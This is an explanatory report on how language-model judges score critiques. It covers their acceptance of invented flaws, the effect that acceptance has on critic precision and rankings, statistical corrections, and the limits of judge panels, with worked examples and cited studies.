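# When language-model judges accept invented flaws in critiques

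## How a language model scores a critique

A critique, such as a code review or a referee's report, points out what is wrong with another piece of work. Language models now write critiques too, and developers use them to catch bugs, help human graders and revise other models' answers. Someone then has to judge how good the critiques are. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) describe human grading as costly and prone to subjectivity in *The Critique of Critique*, and researchers often use a second language model as the grader, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge".

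A critique can name an error that the work does not contain. Unless the judge checks the claim against the work, it may give credit as if the error were real.

### One function, four claims

Suppose a specification asks for the mean of a list of numbers, and for 0 if the list is empty. A programmer submits this:

```
def mean(xs):
    if len(xs) == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(xs) / (len(xs) - 1)
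```

The specification and the function together are the *item*, the piece of work under criticism. For the list [2, 4, 6], the function returns 12 / 2 = 6, but the mean is 4. The wrong divisor is a *seeded flaw*, an error that someone deliberately puts into an item so that the experimenters know what and where it is. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in code review.

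A *critic*, the model that writes the critique, now reviews the function and makes four *claims*, each a statement that the item has a particular flaw:

1. The divisor is wrong.
2. The function fails on a list with one element.
3. The function crashes on an empty list.
4. The function alters the list that the caller passes in.

Claims 1 and 2 are true. Claim 2 describes a consequence of the seeded flaw, since a list of length one makes the divisor zero. Claim 3 is false because the function returns 0 before it reaches the division. Claim 4 is false because `sum` and `len` only read the list. Claims 3 and 4 are *invented flaws*, meaning flaws that the item does not have. They are plausible because many carelessly written mean functions do crash on an empty list, and many functions do modify their inputs.

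Replacing the divisor with `len(xs)` makes the example a *flawless control*, an item that someone has checked and found to contain no flaw, and all four claims are false of it. Controls take work to establish. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of 650 programming problems, half with a correct human-written solution and half with a solution into which GPT-4 had inserted a bug that tests confirmed. Two programmers then assessed every solution, a university lecturer settled 32 disputed cases, and the team dropped two problems. This checking helps when a critic makes an unexpected claim. The critic may have found a real error that nobody recorded, but that is far less likely on a well-checked control than on a seeded item.

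These definitions give three measures, two for the critic and one for the judge. *Claim precision* is the share of a critique's claims that are true, here 2 out of 4. *Flaw recall* is the share of the item's known flaws that the critique identifies, here 1 out of 1. The judge's *false-claim acceptance rate* is the share of invented flaws that it accepts as real. A judge that accepts the empty-list claim and rejects the claim about altering the input has a rate of one half.

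### Is it true, does it match, does it matter?

A judge may answer three different questions about a claim: whether it is true of the item, whether it matches a known flaw, and whether it matters. For the claim that the function uses the wrong divisor, the answer to all three is yes. A complaint that `xs` is an unhelpful variable name might be fair, but it matches no known flaw and matters little. The claim that the function alters its input would matter a great deal if it were true, but it is false. A judge that starts from how serious an alleged flaw sounds will rate an invented flaw like this one highly.

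McAleese and colleagues considered how to compare a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim with one that offers two minor quibbles and no errors. They had human raters use separate seven-point scales to score whether a critique caught the known bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a "fake problem", how concise it was, and how good it was overall. The raters agreed with one another more often about the known bug than about the other attributes. Apparently, at least for people, matching a claim to a description is easier than deciding whether an unlisted complaint is sound.

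Other schemes divide up the scoring differently. Sun and colleagues break a critique into its smallest self-contained statements, label each one true or false, and separately measure how much of a reference critique the statements cover. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a video-captioning project, requires critiques to be accurate, complete and constructive, meaning that they explain how to fix the error. In *CR-Bench-v2*, a benchmark for automated code review, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) have the judge sort each comment into "bug hit", "valid suggestion" or "noise". The "noise" label covers both incorrect comments and comments that are merely irrelevant or impossible to act on, so readers cannot tell from the noise count alone how many claims were false.

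A critique can be partly right. For example, the claim that the last line of a function "divides by too large a number" may point at the right line but get the error backwards, because the divisor is too small. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on errors that models flagged in the work of AI agents, labels such cases "Poor Reasoning" at the correct location, which falls between "Spot On" and "Should Not Have Flagged". *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests judges on whether documents are still current, scores each finding by the reason the judge gives, because a flag for the wrong reason is easy to obtain. Correct verdicts often came with flawed arguments in the FindTheFlaws data, where GPT-4 wrote arguments for and against each program. Programmers found something wrong in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the correct verdict.

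Sometimes a judge cannot settle a claim from the item. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes a checker that compares reviewers' criticisms with the manuscript and can label them "out of scope" or "unclear" as well as refuted, partial or valid. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) require more of the critic by defining a critique as a claim together with a *witness*, such as a counterexample or a failing test, which a verifier can check without assessing the whole answer. The list [5] is a witness for the one-element claim, because the function divides 5 by 0. For the empty-list claim, the critic could only offer the empty list, for which the function returns 0.

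### What a single score leaves out

Many judging prompts omit all this and just call for a rating of the critique's quality, on a scale of 1 to 7 or 1 to 10. A judge can give one without tracing any code, but it then has only the critique's wording to base the rating on.

A cautious critic might write that the function may have trouble with empty lists. A bolder one might write that `mean([])` raises a division error on line 4 because the function divides before it checks the length. The bolder version adds a call, a line and a cause, and every added detail is false. These details make the claim much easier to refute for a judge that looks at the code, but they make it read as the better review to a judge that doesn't.

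In one sample, CriticGPT, the critic model that McAleese and colleagues trained, reviewed a short encryption program. It warned that one library's namespace could collide with that of an older, insecure library, and that the program discarded an authentication tag. Both comments name a specific piece of code and a specific danger. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in the sample is a hallucinated bug but do not mark which, and readers cannot tell from the tone.

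Most evidence that model judges respond to such surface features comes from studies of answers rather than critiques. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which model judges, unlike human judges, marked down expressions of uncertainty, and other work in which models preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites a finding that appeals to authority raise scores even when the prompt warns against them. The same tendencies probably affect how models score critiques, but that is an inference. More directly, in *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark of critiques by models that handle both images and text, GPT-4.1 as judge tended to give higher scores to longer and more elaborate critiques. A critique may be longer because it identifies more flaws, so this tendency alone does not prove that the judge made an error.

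Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 give each of 200 model-written critiques a single overall score from 1 to 7, then compared these scores with ones computed from human labels on every statement. The correlation was 0.39. It rose to 0.89 when GPT-4 labelled the statements one at a time and a formula combined the labels. The comparison somewhat favours the second method, because the human scores used the same division into statements and the same formula. Still, 0.39 is low for a score meant to sum up whether a critique is correct and complete.

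### Three set-ups for the judge

A judge receives the critique and the item, sometimes with a correct answer or a *flaw list*, which records the item's known flaws. *Reference-guided judging* means judging with a correct answer, a model critique or a flaw list in the prompt. The work needed to assess the four claims depends on the set-up.

| Claim | Item alone | Item and correct program | Item and flaw list |
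|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong divisor (true) | Derive the right formula from the specification | Compare the last lines, which differ | Find the claim on the list |
| Fails on one element (true) | Trace the case | Trace the case in both programs | Infer it from the listed flaw |
| Crashes on an empty list (invented) | Notice the early return | See the same early return in both | Not on the list: go back to the item |
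| Alters the input (invented) | Establish that `sum` and `len` only read | See that neither program changes the list | Not on the list: go back to the item |

The item alone gives the judge everything it needs to check a critique of this small function, but nothing requires the judge to look at it. To say what the critic missed, the judge must also find the flaws itself. It may also check only partially. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes verification, in which the judge does its own work, from "frame inheritance", in which the judge accepts another model's account of the problem and checks only within it. On grid puzzles whose rule the solver must infer from examples, frame inheritance explained 89 to 100% of the cases in which a judge passed a wrong solution. Those judges were assessing solutions, but a judge of critiques could make the same mistake.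 If it accepts the critic's claim that the function divides before checking the length, it will wrongly conclude that the function crashes.

The judge can compare the item with a correct program, which works well when the two are nearly identical. If the correct program instead kept a running total in a loop, it would differ from the item on every line, and most of the differences would not be flaws. A correct result alone helps less. If the judge is told only that the mean of [2, 4, 6] is 4, it learns that the function is wrong but not why, and "it alters the input list" becomes a possible explanation. The prompt's wording also matters. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early reference-guided prompt has the judge compare an answer with a reference answer and identify mistakes. *VerifyBench* (2025) tells the judge to rely on the reference alone and not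 to verify the answer itself. That may suit its purpose of grading final results in mathematics, but for claims about how a program behaves, it would forbid the verification that exposes an invented flaw.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's labels for statements from model-written critiques matched the human annotators' labels 88% of the time when the prompt included a reference answer, and 81% of the time when GPT-4 had to work out the answer and the label in one step. GPT-4 had also written the reference answers, and the annotators saw them too, so part of the gain may come from GPT-4 and the annotators relying on the same answers.

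The flaw list settles the divisor claim, but it doesn't include the two invented flaws, so the judge has to decide what their absence means. It could treat every unlisted claim as false, which penalizes a critic for finding a real error that the list omits. It could credit unlisted claims that sound reasonable, which means accepting some invented flaws. Or it could check the claims against the item itself, but judges often don't have the item. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, the model judge decides whether the passages a critic picked out correspond to the inserted error, not whether the critic's claims are true. The CR-Bench-v2 judge receives a description of the known bug, the names of the files that the fix changed, and the review comment, but no code. The main prompt also instructs it to reserve "noise" for comments that seem annoying or unhelpful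 and to label the rest valid. A judge in this position can tell whether a comment matches the bug, but it can only guess whether any other comment is true. These guesses vary widely. One judge counted 42% of a reviewing system's comments as useful, and another counted 97.5% of the same comments as useful.

### The critic's error and the judge's

Two separate mistakes have to occur before an invented flaw earns credit. The critic invents it, and the judge accepts it.

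McAleese and colleagues found many more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs in model-written critiques than in human ones, though training reduced the rate. In Sun and colleagues' data, human annotators judged 72% of the statements in model-written critiques to be true, compared with 88% in human-written ones. Those models date from 2023, and newer critics may well do better. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that five models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt asked for more than just a verdict. In the debate experiments, however, critics endorsed wrong solutions more often than they invented objections to correct ones, whichever models the researchers paired.

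These figures don't show how often the judge accepts an invented flaw. Invented flaws do no harm to the scores if the judge rejects them all, but even a critic that rarely invents flaws would benefit from a judge that accepts every claim. This report is about that mistake by the judge, and its effect on scores and rankings depends on how often it happens and which critics benefit. To measure it, an experimenter needs claims already known to be false, which are easy to produce. Recchia and colleagues got GPT-4 to argue against correct programs by asking it to point out "the bug", and where that failed, they asked for a persuasive case that a bug existed anyway. The experimenter also needs true claims, because a judge that rejected all four claims about the mean function would have a false-claim acceptance rate of zero but would also have rejected the true claim about the wrong divisor.

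## How accepted false claims change scores and rankings

Let *t* be a critic's claim precision. The judge accepts true claims at a rate *a* and invented flaws at a rate *f*, its false-claim acceptance rate. True claims that the judge accepts then make up a share *ta* of everything the critic wrote, and invented flaws that it accepts make up (1 − *t*)*f*. Anyone who takes the judge's verdicts at face value adds the two together:

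*measured precision = ta + (1 − t)f*

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this equation in *Beyond Consensus*, a study of 14 models judging feedback on students' programs, a task similar to scoring critiques. The equation can be rewritten as measured precision = *f* + (*a* − *f*)*t*. Measured precision is then *f* for a critic that invents everything and *a* for one that is always right. If a judge has the same error rates on two critics, *f* cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the measured gap is (*a* − *f*) times the true gap.

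### Two critics, two judges

Critic A makes 4 claims, of which 3 are true, so its precision is 0.75. Critic B makes 10 claims, of which 3 are true, so its precision is 0.30. The table shows the average score each critic would get from each judge. Every judge except the perfect one in the top row accepts 90% of true claims.

| Judge | A's precision | B's precision | A's accepted claims | B's accepted claims |
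|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.75 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 |
| *f* = 0.1 for both critics | 0.70 | 0.34 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| *f* = 0.8 for both critics | 0.875 | 0.83 | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| *f* = 0.1 for A, 0.8 for B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 8.3 |

The strict judge (*f* = 0.1) shrinks the true gap of 0.45 to 0.36, and the credulous judge (*f* = 0.8) shrinks it to 0.045. A is still ahead under the credulous judge, but sampling noise could easily erase its lead. If claims are independent, distinguishing the gap from chance at the usual 95% level takes about 13 claims from each critic with the strict judge and about 475 with the credulous judge.

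*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates scores below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *a*) and understates scores above it. For the strict judge, this threshold is 0.5, so A's score falls a little and B's rises a little. For the credulous judge, it is 0.89, so both scores rise, B's by far more.

The figures for the credulous judge are not far-fetched. The judges that Jain and colleagues tested typically accepted over 96% of valid feedback and over 75% of invalid feedback. At exactly those rates, a true gap of 8.9 percentage points, the distance between the best and worst critics in their data, would show up as less than 2. (They also count redundant explanations of the code as valid, so "valid feedback" is a little broader than "true claims".)

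As long as *a* exceeds *f* and both rates are the same for both critics, the judge's errors cannot reverse the order on average, but they can if *f* differs between the critics. In the last row of the table, B's inventions are more plausible than A's, perhaps because they name a line and a cause, and B wins by 0.13 despite being the worse critic. B's *f* is 0.8 in that row, but a lower value would also reverse the order. With A's *f* at 0.1, B overtakes A once the judge accepts more than about 61% of B's inventions.

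A score that counts accepted flaws favours B even with the strict judge. Both critics found three real flaws, but B gets 3.4 credits and A gets 2.8, because each extra invented flaw adds *f* credits on average and carries no penalty. Scoring against a flaw list lowers *f* but may not bring it to zero, since an invented flaw can match a listed one by chance.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for each rejected claim. For invented claims to lower a score on average, the penalty has to exceed *f* / (1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of invented claims the judge accepts. That threshold is 0.11 credits for the strict judge and 4 for the credulous one. A penalty of 4 would also cut the average value of a true claim from 0.9 credits to 0.5, because the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in ten.

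### What a flawless control adds

Every claim about a flawless control is false, so *t* is zero and the measured precision equals *f*. If critics make 100 claims about flawless controls and the judge accepts 80, the estimate of *f* is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.04.

Scores on flawed items alone don't show how often a critic invents flaws. A measured precision of 0.83 could come from the credulous judge scoring critic B, which invents most of its flaws, or from the strict judge scoring a critic that rarely invents flaws and has a true precision of 0.91.

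Overall agreement with human labels is also a poor measure of how well a judge detects invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback in Jain and colleagues' annotated data was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would agree with the human experts more than 92% of the time.

The experimenter has to estimate *a* from true claims, such as correct descriptions of seeded flaws, because controls provide no information about it. The value of *f* may also differ between controls and flawed items. A critic of a flawed program can produce near misses, such as blaming the right line for the wrong reason, and a judge may well accept those more readily than a complaint about clean code. It seems prudent to have people label some false claims about flawed items too.

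### Undoing the judge's errors

With both rates in hand, the equation can run backwards:

*t = (measured precision − f) / (a − f)*

For B and the credulous judge, the formula gives (0.83 − 0.8) / (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.30, which is B's true precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Lee and colleagues propose it for model judges, with *a* and *f* estimated from a calibration set of examples that both people and the judge have labelled.

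The calibration set doesn't need the same mix of true and false claims as the real evaluation. In one simulation, the share of correct responses was 0.5 in the test data but varied from 0.25 to 0.75 in the calibration data. The corrected score stayed unbiased, while scores from three other ways of using the calibration data drifted from the true value. An experimenter studying critiques can therefore calibrate on an artificial mix of seeded flaws and flawless controls, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in the real evaluation.

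The correction divides by *a* − *f*, which magnifies every error in the inputs. Even if the experimenter knew both rates exactly, scoring 100 of B's claims with the strict judge would give the corrected precision a standard error of about 0.06. With the credulous judge, the standard error would be about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reducing it to 0.06 would take roughly 4,000 claims.

In practice the rates are also estimates. If *f* is really 0.80, B's corrected precision comes out at 0.42 when the calibration set gives an estimate of 0.78, and at 0.125 when it gives 0.82. When *a* = *f*, the judge accepts true and false claims equally often, so the denominator is zero and the correction cannot recover precision.

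Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score. Here *p* is the measured precision over *n* judged claims, and the calibration set has *m*₀ false claims and *m*₁ true ones:

*variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + t²a(1 − a)/m₁ ] / (a − f)²*

Judging more claims shrinks only the first term. With 100 calibration claims of each kind and an unlimited number of judged claims, B's standard error under the credulous judge is still 0.29. Labels for false claims matter more here than labels for true ones, and the best split for B is about three false claims to each true one.

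Even so, it may be better to use the labels directly. If people checked 200 of B's own claims without the judge, the standard error would be 0.032, only slightly higher than the 0.029 with the strict judge. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven current judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers. None was accurate enough for corrected judging to have a lower variance than the same number of human labels used directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences.

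They also ranked six older models by win rate and tested, over 100 random splits of the data, how often each method reproduced the ranking from the human votes.

| Judge | Share of data used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges whose raw rankings were usually wrong. It made GPT-4.1's ranking, which was already mostly right, worse until the calibration set was larger. The judges were assessing which answer people prefer, so the percentages don't transfer to critiques, but the tradeoff between reducing bias and adding noise does.

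Other researchers have had the same noise problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, only three labelled titles were truly absent, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of judge accuracy, 30 of 35 corrected scores were above 1. For 28 of them, the whole confidence interval was above 1, which seems more likely to reflect a failure of the formula's assumptions than sampling error. The correction hardly changed the order of the judges.

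The correction changes scores much less when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a classifier that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, so *a* − *f* is 0.84. The study lists as a limitation the assumption that error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs.

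### Why one correction does not fit every critic

That assumption is the correction's weak point when it is used to compare critics. In the earlier case, the judge accepts 10% of A's invented flaws and 80% of B's. An experimenter who calibrates on A's claims and applies the result to both critics gets 0.75 for A, which is right, and (0.83 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.91 for B, which is too high. The raw scores already wrongly put B ahead by 0.13. The correction widens that gap to 0.16 and makes the wrong ranking look more trustworthy.

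Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error. If a critic's own rates are *a′* and *f′*, correcting its score with *a* and *f* shifts the result by

*[ t(a′ − a) + (1 − t)(f′ − f) ] / (a − f)*

For B the shift is 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.61, which raises B's score from 0.30 to 0.91. Because the shift is multiplied by (1 − *t*), differences in *f* change scores most for the critics that invent the most flaws.

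Fiedler found the same failure in real data, though with answers to exam questions rather than critiques. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge then read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. On engineering questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's. Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 0.012, but it was 0.093 in the raw scores and 0.208 after a correction calibrated on Qwen alone.

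In biology the order reversed. Gemma was actually ahead of Qwen by 0.048, but the raw scores put it behind by 0.127, and the shared correction put it behind by 0.330, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The error came mostly from *a*, the rate at which the judge accepted correct answers, which was 99% for Qwen and 75% for Gemma. A judge can evidently distort a comparison by rejecting correct answers as well as by accepting false ones.

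The obvious fix is to calibrate separately for each critic, but this requires more labels and doesn't make up for a poor judge. With separate calibration, Fiedler's biology estimate was −0.002, with an interval from −0.635 to +0.528. PPI++ did better. It starts from the share of correct answers among a model's own labelled examples and uses the judge only to adjust that figure, giving the judge less weight the worse it is. Its biology estimates, about 0.14 to 0.15, were in the right direction but overstated the lead.

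Fiedler recommends reporting *a* − *f* for each model and treating a clear difference between models as a warning against applying the same correction to them. The absence of a clear difference doesn't show that a shared correction is safe. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the diagnostics looked acceptable, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

If the experimenter knows what drives the judge's errors, a middle course is to sort responses by a feature such as length, correct within each group and then average, as Lee and colleagues suggest in their ICML poster. For critics, the feature that matters most is probably how plausible an invented flaw sounds, which is much harder to measure than length.

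Assuming that a judge's error rates are the same for every critic sometimes works well enough. Jain and colleagues make this assumption and fit all the rates and precisions together. After they calibrated on five critics with human labels, their estimate for a sixth was off by only 1.2 percentage points. But their critics were right about 93% of the time overall, so there were few false claims for variation in *f* to affect. The assumption would be much riskier for a critic like B, with 70% of its claims false.

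### Would a panel of judges help?

Another idea is to have several judges vote. A majority vote is more accurate than its members when each is right more often than not and their errors are independent. But the credulous judge is usually wrong about invented flaws. A majority of three independent copies would accept an invented flaw 90% of the time, up from 80% for a single judge. They would also accept 97% of true claims, up from 90%, but the difference between the two rates would fall from 0.10 to 0.08. Letting any one judge veto a claim works better in this case. The panel would accept 73% of true claims and 51% of false ones, a difference of 0.22.

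Real judges, however, are not independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited juries made by sampling the same model several times. Most of the tasks were to pick the better of two answers. They first predicted each jury's accuracy assuming that the votes were independent. They then used a model in which the chance of a correct vote varies from item to item, so jurors tend to be wrong on the same items.

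Predictions that assumed jurors vote independently had a median error of 0.078 on one dataset and 0.093 on another. Allowing for correlation cut these errors to 0.008 and 0.004. The improvement is large, though it comes partly from fitting, because Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the juries' own votes. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation on one dataset was between 0.944 and 0.972, so a second vote almost always repeats the first. Going from one juror to five raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.463 to 0.482.

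Mixing model families doesn't solve this. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries also did worse than predicted for independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

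When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made their errors more correlated, and the best stable alternative to majority voting closed at most 11% of the shortfall across four datasets. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, which is somewhat better. It also finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not remove the shared errors.

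Using a panel of judges can still reduce bias. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which tests judges on sentiment and toxicity, average bias fell with every judge added, with the largest drop from one to two. Presumably, averaging reduces the errors specific to individual judges but leaves the ones they share.

Kohli cautions that correlations may differ for tasks such as code review, so the programming feedback in Jain and colleagues' study is the best guide available for critiques. Under majority vote, their panel of 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. They then used human labels to help choose a lower threshold, at which four rejections were enough to veto an item. With that threshold, the panel rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

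More than a quarter of the invalid feedback items were accepted by all 14 judges (the paper gives both 26% and 29%). If each judge independently accepted 75% of invalid items, all 14 would accept the same item about 2% of the time. At an 85% acceptance rate, they would do so about 10% of the time. A veto rule cannot catch these unanimously accepted items at any threshold, because no judge rejects them.

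## Agreement between model judges and people on critique quality

Researchers can measure the rates *a* and *f* only on claims that people have labelled. With those labels they could report both rates, but they more often report agreement. People label or score a set of critiques, a model judge does the same, and the researchers compare the results. When the labels are "true" and "false", agreement is the share of statements on which the judge matches the people. When people give scores, agreement is usually a correlation, which is close to 1 if the judge's scores rise and fall with theirs and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Some researchers run the judge with and without a reference in the prompt to see how much the reference helps.

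### Scoring one statement at a time

Sun and colleagues' MetaCritique method has three steps. First, GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review. It then splits the reference critique and the critique being tested into their smallest self-contained statements. Finally, it labels each statement in the tested critique as true or false and decides whether the tested critique covers each statement in the reference critique. People who rated the reference answers and reference critiques on a seven-point scale gave each an average of about 6.5.

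The share of true statements is the critique's precision, *p*, and the share of reference statements it covers is its recall, *r*. The final score, F1, is high only if both are high:

*F1 = 2pr / (p + r)*

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to name the injured person in a sentence saying that Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is injured and in bed. The answer under review, Kevin, is wrong. Vicuna-33B, an open model, wrote a critique that calls the answer correct but its justification unclear. GPT-4 split this critique into seven statements and labelled five of them true, including the statement that Nick is injured. It also found that the critique covered two of the five statements in the reference critique. With *p* = 5/7 and *r* = 2/5, F1 is 20/39, or about 0.51. (The paper's figure gives 10/39, apparently because it leaves out the factor of 2.) Approving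 a wrong answer is the critique's worst mistake, but it counts as only one of the seven statements.

For the main test, Sun and colleagues took 100 flawed answers from 16 datasets covering question answering, reasoning, entailment and summarisation. Each answer had one human-written critique and two model-written ones. Two postgraduates labelled the same statements that GPT-4 labelled, and a third reviewed their work. Another postgraduate then labelled a random sample of 100 statements to show how well a person would do.

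| How the labels were produced | Accuracy on human-written critiques | Accuracy on model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without a prepared reference answer | 86.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 with a reference answer | 89.1% | 88.0% |
| Another person | 90% | 86% |
| Calling every statement true | 87.6% | 71.9% |

With a reference answer, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the extra annotator, whose figures have a standard error of around three percentage points. But on human-written critiques, calling every statement true would have been more accurate than GPT-4 without the reference or any of the other models tested. Giving the same answer every time works less well on the recall task, because only about half of the reference statements were covered. Always answering "covered" would be right about half the time, while GPT-4 was right 85 to 87% of the time.

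F1 had a higher correlation than a single rating for both model-written critiques (0.89 versus 0.39) and human-written ones (0.84 versus 0.51), though the gap was smaller for the human-written critiques.

### What 90% accuracy can hide

High accuracy is weak evidence about *f* when most claims are true, as they were in the programming feedback that Jain and colleagues studied. A judge that accepted 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, roughly the typical rates in that study, would agree with the human experts 91% of the time.

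Sun and colleagues report accuracy for true and false statements together, but their percentages set an upper limit on *f*. The human-written critiques contained 331 statements, of which 41 were false. Given the reference answer, GPT-4 made 36 errors, so it accepted at most 36 of the 41 false statements. The table gives this upper limit for each condition, along with the value of *f* if GPT-4 accepted 95% of true statements.

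| Critiques | Reference answer | False statements | GPT-4's errors | Highest possible *f* | *f* if *a* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 41 of 331 | 45 | 100% | 74% |
| Human-written | Yes | 41 of 331 | 36 | 88% | 52% |
| Model-written | No | 456 of 1,620 | 300 | 66% | 53% |
| Model-written | Yes | 456 of 1,620 | 195 | 43% | 30% |

The lowest possible *f* is zero in every row, since all the errors could be rejections of true statements. The accuracy figures for human-written critiques are therefore almost no evidence of how GPT-4 treats false statements. The figures for model-written critiques are more informative because, if the annotators' labels are right, GPT-4 with a reference answer accepted at most 43% of the false statements, a smaller share than a judge with an *f* of 0.8 would accept.

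The paper's leaderboard suggests how the errors divide. GPT-4 gave the human critics an average precision of 83.2%, while the annotators' labels give 85.4%. If both figures describe the same 100 critiques, which seems likely, GPT-4 rejected more true statements than it accepted false ones. The difference fits a split of the 36 errors in which GPT-4 accepted about 14 false statements, which would put *f* at roughly one third. This estimate is crude because the leaderboard averages over critiques, while the errors are counted over statements. The prompt may explain the strictness, since it instructs GPT-4 to label a statement false unless it is factual, stated in the material or deducible from it. GPT-4 rated coverage higher than the annotators did, with an average recall of 60.7% against their 51.0%.

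Even an exact value of *f* for this data would not be the rate for invented flaws. When Vicuna called the wrong answer correct, it made a false statement but invented no flaw. Other statements are background facts (one example in the splitting prompt lists "Sugar is sweet" as a separate statement), and a judge can get many of these right without assessing any criticism. All 100 answers contain errors, so the general complaint that an answer is wrong is always true, and the data cannot show how GPT-4 judges a complaint about a correct answer.

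The correlation of 0.89 looks like stronger evidence, but most of it doesn't depend on checking whether statements are true. Imagine a judge that measures recall exactly as GPT-4 does but accepts every statement as true. Its precision is always 1, so its F1 is 2*r* / (1 + *r*), which ranks critiques in the same order as recall alone. Sun and colleagues report how well recall alone ranks critiques, so this judge's result is known:

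| Judge | Rank correlation, human-written critiques | Rank correlation, model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single score | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Measures recall, accepts every statement | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, full F1 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

A judge with an *f* of 100% would match the human ranking far better than GPT-4's single score does. For human-written critiques, it would do as well as the full method. Checking whether statements were true improved the ranking only for model-written critiques, which contain more false statements.

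The open-source version of MetaCritique used WizardLM 70B as its truth-checker. WizardLM was 72.3% accurate on model-written critiques, barely above the 71.9% that would have come from calling everything true. This version's scores still had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores.

### Scoring whole critiques against a reference

Showing the judge a good critique and asking how the tested one compares takes fewer model calls than splitting critiques into statements. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on nine tasks, including translation, summarisation, mathematics and code, with answers that ranged from poor to correct. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the reference critiques, using the correct answers for mathematics and code, and people checked and revised them. The reference critique counts as 8 out of 10, and the judge scores other critiques above or below it.

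Lan and colleagues tested whether model judges could be trusted to score critiques. They collected critiques from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two smaller models trained as critics, and three people scored the quality of each critique. Four models then scored the same critiques with and without the reference.

| Judge | Rank correlation with people, with reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.47 |
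| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The average for people was 0.79. The reference clearly helped the three better judges. GPT-4 Turbo may have had an advantage, though, because it had drafted the references and a model from the same family had written some of the critiques. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited, so a reference seems useful only to a judge that can already make the comparison.

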